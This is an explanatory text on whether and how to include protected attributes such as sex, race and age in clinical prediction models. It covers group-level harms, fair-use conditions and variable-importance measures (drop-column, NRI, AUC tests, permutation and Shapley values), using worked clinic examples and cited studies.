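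Choosing a model by its average performance can also harm a group. Suppose a hospital with 900 male and 100 female patients compares two models that use sex as an input with one that doesn't. Compared with the model that doesn't use sex, the first makes 45 fewer errors among men but 5 more among women, while the second makes 30 fewer among men and 2 fewer among women. The usual selection procedure would pick the first model, which harms women, because it reduces total errors by 40 and the second reduces them by 32.

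A small group's training data can also be unrepresentative by chance. In another example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, a group of 125 people has 60 cases and 65 non-cases in the training data, so the aware model predicts that everyone in the group is a non-case. In the wider population, 52% of the group are cases, so the blind model, which predicts that they are all cases, would be right more often. The number of people needed to be confident that an improvement is real is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many people.

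### Sleep apnea and the fair use conditions

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for what they call the fair use of group attributes. They apply to every group, including combinations such as women over 60:

- The group's expected error with the aware model is no higher than with the blind model.
- The group's expected error is no higher when its members report their own attributes than it would be if they reported those of any other group.

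If a model breaks either condition, some people would get more accurate predictions by withholding their attributes or lying about them. A developer can test both conditions by training one extra model, the blind one. The ideal aware model in the clinic meets both conditions when they are measured by cost instead of error. Women's cost would rise from 355 to 415 if the records listed them as men, and men's would rise from 390 to 570 if the records listed them as women. The conditions assume that people want accurate predictions, so they are less suitable for polar predictions such as those used in lending or detention. They also apply to group averages, so they don't guarantee that each member of a group benefits.

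The main example is a logistic regression that predicts obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The aware model added sex and three age categories, without interactions. The table shows the error rates in the training data.

| Patients | Number | Error, blind | Error, aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
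| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding sex and age lowered the overall error but raised it for men under 30 and women over 60. The increases amount to only about one extra error among the young men and three among the older women, but they occurred in the data the researchers used to fit the model, so they can't be due to a difference between training patients and new ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that if a model fits each group's training data as well as any model of its type could, adding group attributes can't raise any group's training error. This logistic regression didn't fit every group that well, either because it had no interactions or because fitting maximizes the likelihood of the outcomes rather than minimizing the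 number of errors.

Results were worse on patients held out of training, in a test where the researchers had adjusted the data to even out the ratio of cases to non-cases across groups. Adding sex and age raised the overall error from 33.2% to 34.2%. No group's error fell, and one group's rose by 9.6 percentage points.

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the same comparison on six sets of clinical records, including the apnea data. Most of the models predicted deaths in intensive care. All were logistic regressions with one-hot encoding, which gives each category of an attribute its own yes-or-no input. At least one group had a statistically significant violation of fair use in four of the six datasets when they measured error, and in five when they measured AUC or calibration. They used a 10% significance level, which is lenient when each dataset has four or six groups, so some of these violations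 could be due to chance.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also examined a model that predicts death among about 2,000 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race lowered the overall error rate but significantly raised it for Black men and for men recorded as neither Black nor White. Predictions for men in the latter group would have been more accurate if their records had listed a different race. The researchers recommend including race in a clinical model only when there is evidence that it helps.

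Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, also found that errors fell overall but rose in some groups. They used a neural network to predict whether patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days, and tested it on 13,337 patients. Adding age and race prevented about 58 errors among White patients but caused about 23 among non-White patients. The smallest group, non-White patients aged 18 to 45, had the largest increase, with 2.2 more errors per 100 people.

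When the researchers predicted the length of the stay instead, adding the same two attributes reduced the error in all four groups, and most of all for younger non-White patients. Including the attributes therefore doesn't always make predictions worse for that group. The result for stays over three days is also very uncertain. Cornelis and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, any test of whether every group gained at least 0.2 points in accuracy would be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

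### Interaction terms and separate models

In the example of the test that works only in men, adding an interaction between sex and the test result would fix the problem, because the model could then return the true risk for all four kinds of patient. At the 25% threshold, men's cost would fall back to 80, and women's would fall from 140 to 120 because the model would stop flagging women who test positive. In the example with sex and age, a separate constant for each combination, such as young women, would be enough.

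A developer can also train a separate model for each group, which lets each input's effect differ between groups. But each model then learns from fewer people. Khor and colleagues tried both approaches in their study of colorectal cancer recurrence. Each gap in the next table is the difference between the highest and lowest rates among racial or ethnic groups.

| | Race-neutral | Race-sensitive | All interactions | Separate models |
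|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rates, points | 8.9 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Gap in false positive rates, points | 5.6 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| AUC, all patients | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Standardized net benefit, all patients | 65.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% | 63.9% |

Separate models nearly eliminated the gap in false negative rates, but much of this came from missing more recurrences among White patients, whose false negative rate rose from 3.1% to 8.4%. The false negative rate for Hispanic patients fell from 12.0% to 8.3%, but their false positive rate rose from 70% to 86%. False negative rates for the other two groups hardly changed. A developer who judged the models only by how equal their false negative rates were would have chosen the separate models, even though they had a lower net benefit than the race-neutral model in all four groups at this threshold.

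Khor and colleagues think the more complex models probably didn't help because the samples were small. Only about 60 of the 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, and each round of training used about four fifths of these patients. With all the interactions included, the calibration slope for this group was 0.58, meaning the predictions were far too spread out, which is typical of a model that has fitted chance patterns in its training data.

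Separate models have worked better in some other settings. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning* reports that, in a study of a large online lender in Mexico, separate models for men and women made credit allocation fairer with little effect on predictive performance. In the sleep apnea data, separate models reduced the overall test error from 33.2% to 26.2%, although one group's error rose by 7.8 points.

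Suriyakumar and colleagues found no method that prevented harm in every dataset. In one dataset of patients with cardiogenic shock, a logistic regression with separate terms for sex and age harmed older men. Giving each combination of sex and age its own term fixed this but harmed older women.

### A gap that remained after every change to training

Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, tried several remedies for performance disparities in a neural network that predicts heart failure within five years from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They tested it on about 160,000 ECGs from Stanford Hospital. The overall AUC was similar for all racial groups, at 0.77 to 0.79, but among patients under 40 it was 0.69 for Black patients and at least 0.80 for White, Hispanic and Asian patients.

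The researchers added race, age and sex to the network in two ways, either alongside the ECG signal or after the network had condensed the signal into a short list of numbers. Neither significantly improved the AUC for any group defined by race and age. The gap among young patients shrank somewhat, but partly because predictions for the other groups got worse. Neither training a separate model for each racial group nor training on equal numbers from each group removed the gap.

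The last two remedies also reduced the amount of training data, because Black patients were only 4% of the sample and the researchers cut the other groups to the same size. The experiment therefore can't show whether equalizing the groups by collecting more data on Black patients would help. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the network may misread ECG patterns that are common in healthy young Black women but can indicate disease in White patients. Including race as an input could help a network interpret such patterns, but only if the training data contained enough examples.

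Unequal representation doesn't always cause such a gap. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, detected weak pumping by the heart's main chamber with a network that had already learned general features of ECGs. The network performed about equally well for women and men even when the researchers trained it for this task on only one sex, and it worked well in every racial group after training on only White or only non-White patients. Detecting a weakness that is already present may be easier than predicting heart failure years ahead, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

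Kaur and colleagues had more success with separate thresholds. For each group, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. For Black women under 40, lowering the threshold from 20% to 15% raised sensitivity by 21 points. The network still ranks these women less accurately than other women their age. The F1 score counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and Kaur and colleagues recommend that hospitals choose weights that suit their use of the model.

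### Choosing a model for each group

A developer can also train a blind model, an aware model and separate models, then use whichever works best for each group. Suriyakumar and colleagues did this for the patients with kidney injury. They removed the harm to the two groups of men whose error had risen by going back to the blind model for those groups.

On the data used to choose each group's model, no group does worse than it would with the blind model, but a group might do worse on new patients. The best of three uncertain results tends to look better than it is, especially in a small group, so the developer should choose the model with one set of patients and measure its performance with another. The hospital must also know each patient's group to apply the right model, so even patients who get the blind model's predictions have to report their attributes. The approach isn't available where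 the law forbids treating groups differently.

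## The change in a metric as a measure of importance

A developer who has trained both an aware and a blind model can treat the difference in their performance as the importance of the protected attribute. This is drop-column importance, the loss in a chosen metric when the developer retrains the model without a variable. Statisticians call it LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out" (a covariate is an input). In the car loan study, sex had a drop-column importance of 0.0003, measured by AUC.

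### One attribute, many values

A variable's importance depends on the metric and, for some metrics, on the threshold. The next table shows how adding sex changes three metrics in the clinic example, for all 2,000 patients together.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +9.0 points | −12.1 points | +15.9 points | 300 |
| 35% | −3.0 points | +24.2 points | −12.0 points | 300 |
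| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 35%, sex has negative importance for accuracy, although both models are ideal. The aware model finds 120 more cases and raises 180 more false alarms. Accuracy counts the two kinds of error equally, so it falls. But a clinic that chooses a 35% threshold regards a missed case as almost twice as bad as a false alarm, so it is better off with the aware model.

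Other metrics don't need a threshold. Adding sex raises the AUC by 0.026. It also raises the log-likelihood from −902.1 to −874.6. The log-likelihood is the sum over all patients of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome. These totals are hard to interpret, so *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) uses a rescaled version, which is 0 for a model that gives everyone the base rate and 1 for a perfect model. On this scale, adding sex improves the clinic's model from 0.194 to 0.218.

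### Net reclassification improvement

Medical researchers often use another measure, the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which Pencina and colleagues introduced in 2008. It counts people who move to a higher or lower risk category when the model gains a variable:

NRI = (share of cases moving up − share of cases moving down) + (share of non-cases moving down − share of non-cases moving up)

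With a single threshold there are only two categories, so the NRI is the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity, as *Development and validation of two SCORE-based cardiovascular risk prediction models* explains. In the clinic, the NRI of sex is 0.04 at the 25% threshold and 0.12 at the 35% threshold.

The NRI is three times as large at the 35% threshold as at the 25% threshold, but the benefit to patients is similar. Adding sex raises net benefit by the equivalent of 20 cases found at 25% and 23 at 35%. The NRI differs so much because it adds a share of cases to a share of non-cases. At every threshold, it therefore gives one case the weight of as many non-cases as there are per case in the data, which is about three in the clinic. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, advises researchers to report the two parts separately so that readers can weight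 them themselves.

A version without categories counts any rise or fall in a person's score, however small. Its value for sex in the clinic is 0.34, even if the clinic uses a 45% threshold and no decision changes.

The main criticism is that the NRI can be large for a variable that carries no information. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The net reclassification index (NRI)*, show that this can happen when the risk models fit poorly. Suppose the clinic adds a column of coin flips to its blind model. The retrained model gives the column no weight, but chance variation in training changes the three scores from 7.5%, 30% and 60% to 6%, 31% and 62%. Scores rise for most cases, who have middle or high results, and fall for most non-cases, who have low results. The category-free NRI is 0.93, far higher than for sex, yet the AUC is unchanged and the mean squared error is slightly worse.

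Fan and colleagues note that poor fit can't inflate measures based on the ROC curve, net benefit or squared error in this way. Kerr, Wang and colleagues, in *Net Reclassification Indices*, found that the category-free NRI can overstate a variable's value even in independent validation data, and they prefer the change in net benefit as a single-number measure. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, describe a reply by Leening and colleagues defending the NRI, which notes that standard fitting methods automatically match the average predicted risk to the observed rate. But matching the average doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for people at high or low risk.

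### The case for drop-column importance

If a law or a hospital's policy bans sex as a model input, drop-column importance is the performance that the developer would lose. The model is retrained without the column, so it can use the remaining inputs to compensate, as it would under a real ban. Permutation importance shuffles the column in an already trained model, which can't adjust in this way.

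A developer can also calculate a confidence interval for the change in the metric. Lei and colleagues describe a simple method in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). The developer trains both models on half of the data, then calculates the difference between their prediction errors for each person in the other half. The average difference is the variable's importance. The developer calculates the interval from how much the differences vary between people, using the standard formula for an average. The method works with any kind of model and doesn't require the model to be correct.

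Lei and colleagues tested this measure on simulated data with 200 observations and 500 variables, of which only five affected the outcome. Their regression selected all five, plus 12 irrelevant ones. They then dropped each of the 17 in turn and calculated intervals for the median increase in error. The intervals for the five relevant variables were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were all around zero.

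In the clinic, adding sex lowers the mean squared error by 0.0053. If the two models were ideal and the clinic tested them on 1,000 patients, the 95% interval would run from about 0.001 to 0.009. With 200 patients, it would include zero.

Lei and colleagues' interval applies to the two models that the developer trained. Williamson and colleagues instead estimate the difference between the best possible models with and without the variable. This "intrinsic" importance can't be negative, because the best model can ignore a useless input. The difference between two trained models can be negative, as it was for gender and race in Pan and Zhang's logistic regression for high school dropout.

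To estimate intrinsic importance, Williamson and colleagues train flexible models on part of the data and measure their performance on the rest, rotating the parts. In their simulations, intervals for random forests were unreliable without this splitting. They applied the method to 611 HIV viruses to find which groups of genetic features predict resistance to an antibody. The most important groups ranked similarly across metrics, but the importance values and p-values depended heavily on the metric.

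### Columns that carry the same information

The most common objection to drop-column importance is that it depends on which other variables are in the model. Suppose the clinic's records contain a second column that duplicates sex, such as a title of Mr. or Ms. Dropping only one of the columns does not change the AUC, because the model can use the other, but dropping both lowers it by 0.026. A developer who tested one column at a time would find that neither was important.

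In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) call this "correlation distortion" and warn that a user could wrongly conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on the variable. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) repeats the warning for studies of who benefits from a treatment.

Partial duplicates have a similar but weaker effect. The next table includes the version of the clinic that records height, which is a proxy for sex but has no effect on the disease.

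| Inputs before the drop | Column dropped | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Test result, sex | Sex | 0.026 |
| Test result, sex, height | Sex | 0.005 |
| Test result, height | Height | 0.021 |
| Test result, sex, height | Height | 0 |
| Test result, sex, title | Sex | 0 |
| Test result, sex, title | Sex and title | 0.026 |

Height looks nearly as important as sex if the model leaves out sex, and useless if the model includes it. Both results correctly measure how much predictive performance the clinic would lose by removing height from that model. They are misleading only if someone reads them as the effect of sex or height on the disease.

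One remedy is to drop related columns together, which *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) recommends when variables are correlated. Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell note in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) that the definition extends easily to several variables. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the variable of interest, adding its closest correlates one by one, and plotting the importance of the growing group. For a protected attribute, the right group depends on what a ban would cover. If the clinic couldn't use sex, it presumably couldn't use titles either, so the relevant loss is 0.026. In the car loan study, removing sex alone lowered AUC by 0.0003, but removing it with marital status, income and occupation lowered AUC by 0.0088.

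Another remedy is to adjust for the correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman divide the reduction in mean squared error by the part of the variable's variance that the other inputs can't predict. With the attribute coded as 0 or 1, that part is the average of p(x) × (1 − p(x)). In the clinic, it is 0.25 without height and 0.09 with height. Sex reduces the mean squared error by 0.0053 without height and 0.0019 with it, but the adjusted importance is 0.021 in both cases. This is the average squared risk gap between men and women, so it measures how much risk differs by sex at equal test results. If another input perfectly duplicates the attribute, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it is then sensible to conclude that the data can't show the variable's importance.

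The adjustment removes the effect of correlation completely only in special cases, such as linear models. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) defines a measure that removes it in general, based on the importance the variable would have if it were independent of the other inputs. But this requires predictions for combinations that hardly occur in the data, such as hospital patients marked M with several past pregnancies. With so few examples, the predictions can be far off and the confidence intervals very wide. In their 2023 paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman, who also proposed the 2021 measure, call the correction a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the simpler adjusted version.

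*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether to remove the effect of correlation depends on what the user wants importance to mean. A developer who has to decide whether to collect patients' sex needs the unadjusted loss. A researcher who wants to know whether men and women with the same test results differ in risk should use the adjusted version or, better, report the risk gap itself.

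### Why the AUC changes so little

Cook notes that many promising markers for heart disease are strongly associated with the disease but hardly change the AUC. Even a large change in someone's risk doesn't affect the AUC unless it changes that person's rank. At the clinic, men's odds of disease are more than twice women's at every test result, but adding sex changes the ranking in only 13% of the pairs of a case and a non-case. According to Enserro and Miller, the AUC rises especially slowly when it is already high.

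The AUC also reflects changes in ranking that have no practical effect. At the 25% threshold, adding sex changes decisions only for women with middle results. Comparisons between men and women with middle results account for 47% of the gain in AUC. The other 53% comes from patients with low or high results, whose decisions stay the same.

A metric tied to the threshold, such as net benefit, avoids both problems, but the developer has to justify the threshold. The log-likelihood and the mean squared error are useful when there is no agreed threshold, because they respond to changes in the predicted risks as well as in their ranking. Cook recommends starting with the likelihood, since a variable that doesn't improve it is unlikely to have any clinical impact. She adds that an improvement in likelihood may still be too small, or limited to too few people, to affect decisions.

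### Averages over the whole population

An overall change can also hide large changes within groups, as it did for Black and Hispanic patients in the emergency department study. Even when the average improves, many individual predictions can get worse. In the clinic, adding sex to the model moves the score further from the actual outcome for every woman with the disease and every man without it, a total of 875 of the 2,000 patients.

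The choice of metric also matters when importance is calculated separately for each group. In the clinic, the importance of sex measured by AUC is exactly zero among both women and men, because adding sex doesn't change how patients rank within either group. Measured by mean squared error, it is 0.0053 in each. A developer who checked only the AUC within each group would conclude that sex made no difference to women, even at the threshold where 300 of them lose their flags.

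### Noise from retraining

*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* raises the further objection that retraining produces an entirely different model, which may not be comparable with the original. When training involves chance, as it does with neural networks, two models trained on the same columns can differ in AUC by more than the attribute adds. The attribute's measured importance may then be too large, too small or even negative.

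The developer can estimate this noise by training each model many times and comparing the average difference with the spread between runs. Giving both models the same starting weights and the same order of training records, as Licoppe and colleagues did, reduces the noise. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids retraining: keep the trained model and replace the variable with values that are plausible given the person's other inputs. However, this measures how much that model relies on the variable, not how well a model trained without it could perform.

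Some errors in importance estimates remain however often the developer retrains the model. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear relationship and estimated importance with ordinary random forests. The estimates were too low, and the error grew with the correlation between inputs. They got much better estimates by fitting a linear regression first and using the forest only for what the regression left unexplained.

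### The dispute over testing

Medical researchers traditionally tested first whether a new variable's coefficient (its weight in the regression) differed from zero, and then whether adding the variable improved the AUC. Sometimes the first test was significant and the second was not, which seemed to mean that the variable was associated with the outcome but didn't improve prediction.

Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved that the two tests have the same null hypothesis. If a variable changes anyone's true risk given the other inputs, adding it must raise the AUC of the ideal model. The proof for the AUC has three steps:

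- The ideal model with the variable ranks people as well as possible, so its ROC curve is never below the other model's. If the areas are equal, the two curves must be the same at every point.
- If the curves are the same, the two sets of risk scores have the same distribution, and therefore the same variance.
- The variance of the scores with the variable exceeds the variance without it by the average squared difference between each person's two scores. If the variances are equal, that difference is zero, so everyone has the same score under both models.

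The average squared difference in the last step is also the reduction in mean squared error, which is 0.0053 in the clinic. The theorem concerns ideal models, so a coefficient can be used to test for improvement only if the regression has roughly the right form. The theorem also doesn't imply that the improvement changes any decision at a particular threshold.

The two tests can still disagree in practice, because one detects real effects much more often. Pepe and colleagues simulated a baseline model with an AUC of 0.7 and added a second variable that was either useless or moderately useful. They used a 5% significance level, so a valid test should find an effect about 5% of the time when the variable is useless. The DeLong test in the next table is the standard way to compare two AUCs.

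| Test | Useless variable, 100 people | Useless variable, 1,000 people | Useful variable, 100 people | Useful variable, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 4.8% | 5.1% | 38.8% | 90.8% |
| AUC change, DeLong | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| AUC change, resampling and refitting | 1.2% | 1.4% | 18.3% | 66.6% |

The DeLong test is far too conservative here because it treats the scores as fixed measurements, even though they depend on weights estimated from the same data. Pepe and colleagues also calculated that an AUC test with a false positive rate of exactly 5% would detect the useful variable 79.9% of the time with 1,000 people. Most of the gap between 90.8% and 28.0% is therefore due to the invalid test rather than to the AUC itself. This partly answers the complaint that the AUC is insensitive, although the change in AUC is still often small.

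Pepe and colleagues found the same pattern in 284 patients with a suspected narrowing of the kidney artery. Adding a blood test for creatinine raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.82. The p-value was below 0.001 for the coefficient and 0.014 for the DeLong test. When they added random noise to the blood test results, the p-values were 0.009 and 0.12, so only the coefficient test was still significant.

A nonsignificant change in AUC is therefore weak evidence that a protected attribute is redundant. But a significant coefficient doesn't show that the attribute is useful, because even a tiny effect can be significant in a large enough sample. Pepe and colleagues recommend testing the coefficient once and then estimating the size of the improvement. Researchers who do test performance should test whether the improvement exceeds a minimum worthwhile amount. Williamson and colleagues offer such a test,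 which measures the two models' performance on separate parts of the data.

Estimating the size of a change in AUC requires a reliable confidence interval. *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve* (Heller, Seshan and colleagues, 2017) shows that the estimated difference in AUC doesn't follow a normal distribution when the added variable is useless. When the variable is useful but the true difference is small, the distribution is skewed. In simulations with 500 people, a baseline AUC of 0.70 and a true difference of 0.01, the usual 95% interval contained the true difference only 89% of the time. An interval based on the square root of the difference contained it 94% of the time.

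Heller and colleagues applied their method to 206 patients with pancreatic growths. Recent weight loss was clearly associated with high-risk growths (p = 0.006), and adding it raised the AUC from 0.794 to 0.813. The confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.0008 to 0.052, so the researchers couldn't tell whether weight loss would improve decisions about surgery enough to matter. Enserro and Miller recommend an interval based on recalculating the difference in many resampled copies of the data. In their simulations, the usual normal interval was appropriate only when the added variable had a strong effect.

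### What to report with the overall change

A developer who reports the importance of a protected attribute should name the metric, list the other inputs and give an interval for the estimate. The report should also show who is affected, by giving each group's sensitivity and specificity under both models and the number of people in each group who gain or lose a flag. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* likewise says that the added value of a medical test depends on the information doctors already have and on whether the result changes their decisions.

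The next table does this for the clinic that records height, at the 25% threshold. Adding sex raises the overall AUC by 0.005.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gained a flag | 0 | 30, including 12 cases |
| Lost a flag | 30, including 6 cases | 0 |
| Sensitivity, blind to aware | 57.3% to 54.1% | 80.0% to 83.9% |
| Specificity, blind to aware | 84.8% to 87.7% | 67.8% to 65.2% |

Both models flag 700 patients, so you can't tell from the total number of flags that 60 decisions changed. Reports should count gained and lost flags separately, even within a group, because they can cancel out. Reports should also give the number of cases among the changed decisions, so that readers can apply their own view of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

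If training involves chance, some decisions would change even if the developer retrained the model with the same columns. The developer should count those changes too, and attribute only the excess over that number to the protected characteristic.

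## Reading permutation and Shapley importance for gender

Most software that reports variable importance gives permutation importance, which comes from shuffling one column of the data, or Shapley values, which divide a person's score among the inputs. It does this without retraining the model. Both measures can disagree with drop-column importance, and neither shows whether a model is fair to women and men.

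### Shuffling a column

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works with any model. The developer measures the trained model's performance on records that were preferably held out of training. They then shuffle one column, so that each person gets the entry of someone picked at random, and leave the other columns and the outcomes unchanged. They test the same model on the altered records, and the loss in performance is the column's importance. The result varies slightly with each shuffle, so developers usually average several.

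In the clinic example, shuffling sex gives about half of the patients the wrong entry. At the 25% threshold, the aware model flags every patient with a high result, but flags patients with a middle result only if they are recorded as M. After the shuffle, among patients with middle results, it starts flagging 150 women, including 30 cases, and stops flagging 150 men, including 60 cases.

| At the 25% threshold | False alarms | Missed cases | Accuracy | Cost |
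|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware model | 340 | 135 | 76.25% | 745 |
| Blind model | 580 | 75 | 67.25% | 805 |
| Aware model, sex shuffled | 370 | 165 | 73.25% | 865 |

Measured by accuracy, the drop-column importance of sex is 9 points and its permutation importance is 3 points. If a missed case counts as much as three false alarms, drop-column importance is 60 and permutation importance is 120, so the order reverses. The blind model flags everyone with a middle result, which causes many false alarms but finds more cases than the aware model does. Shuffling sex adds a few errors of both kinds, and the extra missed cases are weighted more heavily.

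Drop-column importance is the right measure for judging a ban on using sex as a predictor. Permutation importance is more relevant to a clinic that suspects many entries in its sex column are wrong.

Permutation importance measured by mean squared error is 0.0106, exactly twice the drop-column figure. The shuffled score is wrong by the full risk gap for half of the patients, while the blind score is wrong by half the gap for everyone, and squaring gives the larger errors more weight.

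### Dividing a score among the inputs

Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In a predictive model, the method divides the difference between a person's score and the average score among the model's inputs.

The aware model gives a woman with a middle test result a score of 20%. The average score is 24.75%, so her sex and test result together account for −4.75 points. The Shapley calculation reveals these inputs one at a time and records how the expected score changes. If sex comes first, the expected score falls from 24.75% to 18.5%, the average for women, then rises to 20% with the test result. If the test result comes first, the expected score rises to 30%, then falls to 20% with sex.

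| Order | Contribution of sex | Contribution of test result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | −6.25 | +1.5 |
| Test result first | −10 | +5.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −8.1 | +3.4 |

The number of orders grows from two with two inputs to more than 3.6 million with ten. Programs such as SHAP, the best-known software for this purpose, therefore use approximations, or shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

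The developer averages the absolute values of the contributions to get a single figure for each variable across the whole clinic. Sex contributes 6.25 points on average and the test result 17.25. If the signs were kept, the contributions of sex would average zero, because sex lowers women's scores by as much as it raises men's.

These figures describe scores, not decisions. They stay the same if the clinic moves its threshold to 45%, where sex changes nobody's decision.

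### What a regression coefficient adds

A logistic regression without interactions, fitted to the clinic's data, would give sex a coefficient of about 0.88, meaning that men's odds of disease are about 2.4 times those of women with the same test result. Unlike an average of absolute Shapley values, the coefficient shows which sex has the higher risk.

Simple formulas connect the coefficient to the other measures. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that in a linear regression, the permutation importance of an input is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, with squared error as the metric. A large difference between women and men therefore produces little importance if nearly everyone in the data is the same sex. For the usual Shapley values of a linear model, Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature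 Attributions Distributions*, gives the formula:

Shapley value = coefficient × (person's value − average value)

Half of the clinic's patients are men, so on the log-odds scale sex adds 0.44 for each man and subtracts 0.44 for each woman.

The coefficient compares people whose other inputs are the same. It changes if the developer adds an input related to both sex and the outcome, and it doesn't show how many people receive a decision that depends on their sex.

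### Shuffled records that match nobody

Sex and the test result are unrelated in the clinic, so every shuffled record resembles some real patient. In most data the columns are related, and shuffling one can produce records that resemble no real person. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model receives both gender and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status makes it score about as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

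The training data included no such people, so the model has to extrapolate to make predictions for them. Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences on 2,000 simulated records with ten inputs whose true effects were known. When two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked both above three other inputs with the same true effect, and often above an input with a 20% larger effect. Linear regressions kept the right order because a straight line still gives sensible predictions beyond the data.

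Random forests err here because they predict by averaging the outcomes of similar training records. Where there is no training data, the closest records may differ from the shuffled record in every input, so even an irrelevant column can change the prediction. A 2021 version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.

Both measures can be more misleading with other models. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions to a standard set of Boston house prices. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was 84. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the error rose by only 0.72. For one house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars),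 SHAP gave the property tax rate a contribution of 448, because it used predictions as low as −1,000 for altered versions of the house. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, probably because its predictions are averages of recorded prices and can't fall outside their range.

An even simpler problem arises if the clinic's records also contain a title of Mr. or Ms. One aware model could use the sex column and ignore the title, while another used the title and ignored the sex column. The two would give every real patient the same score. But shuffling sex would create records in which sex and title don't match, such as a patient marked M and addressed as Ms., and the models disagree only about these. The shuffling would therefore reduce the first model's accuracy by 3 points and leave the second's unchanged. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without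 impossible data*, call permutation importance a "one way diagnostic", convincing when it is low but not when it is high. Even low importance, however, shows only that the model makes little use of that column. The model may still get the same information from another column, as the second model does from the title.

One remedy is to shuffle sex only among patients whose other inputs are the same. In the version of the clinic that records height, 90% of tall patients are men, so most tall men would swap entries with other tall men. The permutation importance of sex, measured by squared error, would then be 0.0038, compared with 0.0106 for an ordinary shuffle. This is again twice the drop-column figure, because both measures now reflect only the information that sex adds to height and the test result. With many inputs, the developer has to estimate which values are plausible for each person,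 and may get this wrong.

Retraining also avoids the problem. In a data set of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it and much lower when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data.

### How proxies share the credit

Shapley values also depend on how the calculation treats related inputs. At each step, the software averages over the inputs it hasn't revealed yet. The interventional version fills them in with values from people picked at random, which breaks the correlations and can create combinations of values that no real person has. It is also called "true to the model", because an input the model doesn't use always gets zero. The observational version, also called "true to the data", averages over people who match on the inputs revealed so far, and it can give a nonzero value to an input the model doesn't use.

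The two versions agree in the original clinic. They differ when the records include height or a title, even if the aware model uses only the test result and the sex column. The next table gives average contributions in points, ignoring signs.

| Columns in the calculation | Version | Test result | Sex | Height or title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result, sex | Either | 17.25 | 6.25 | |
| Test result, sex, height | Interventional | 17.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
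| Test result, sex, height | Observational | 17.25 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| Test result, sex, title | Interventional | 17.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Test result, sex, title | Observational | 17.25 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The model is the same in all five rows. In the observational version, each proxy receives some of the importance due to sex, and a perfect duplicate receives half. With several duplicates, sex would look unimportant. Mase and colleagues repeat a warning from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that a protected attribute can look less important than it is when the calculation also includes a related column.

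The interventional version doesn't reliably avoid this, because training can divide the weight between the columns. If a fitted model relied half on sex and half on the title, each would get part of the credit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes the same point about race and ZIP code, where the division can be correct for the model and still mislead people about the source of discrimination.

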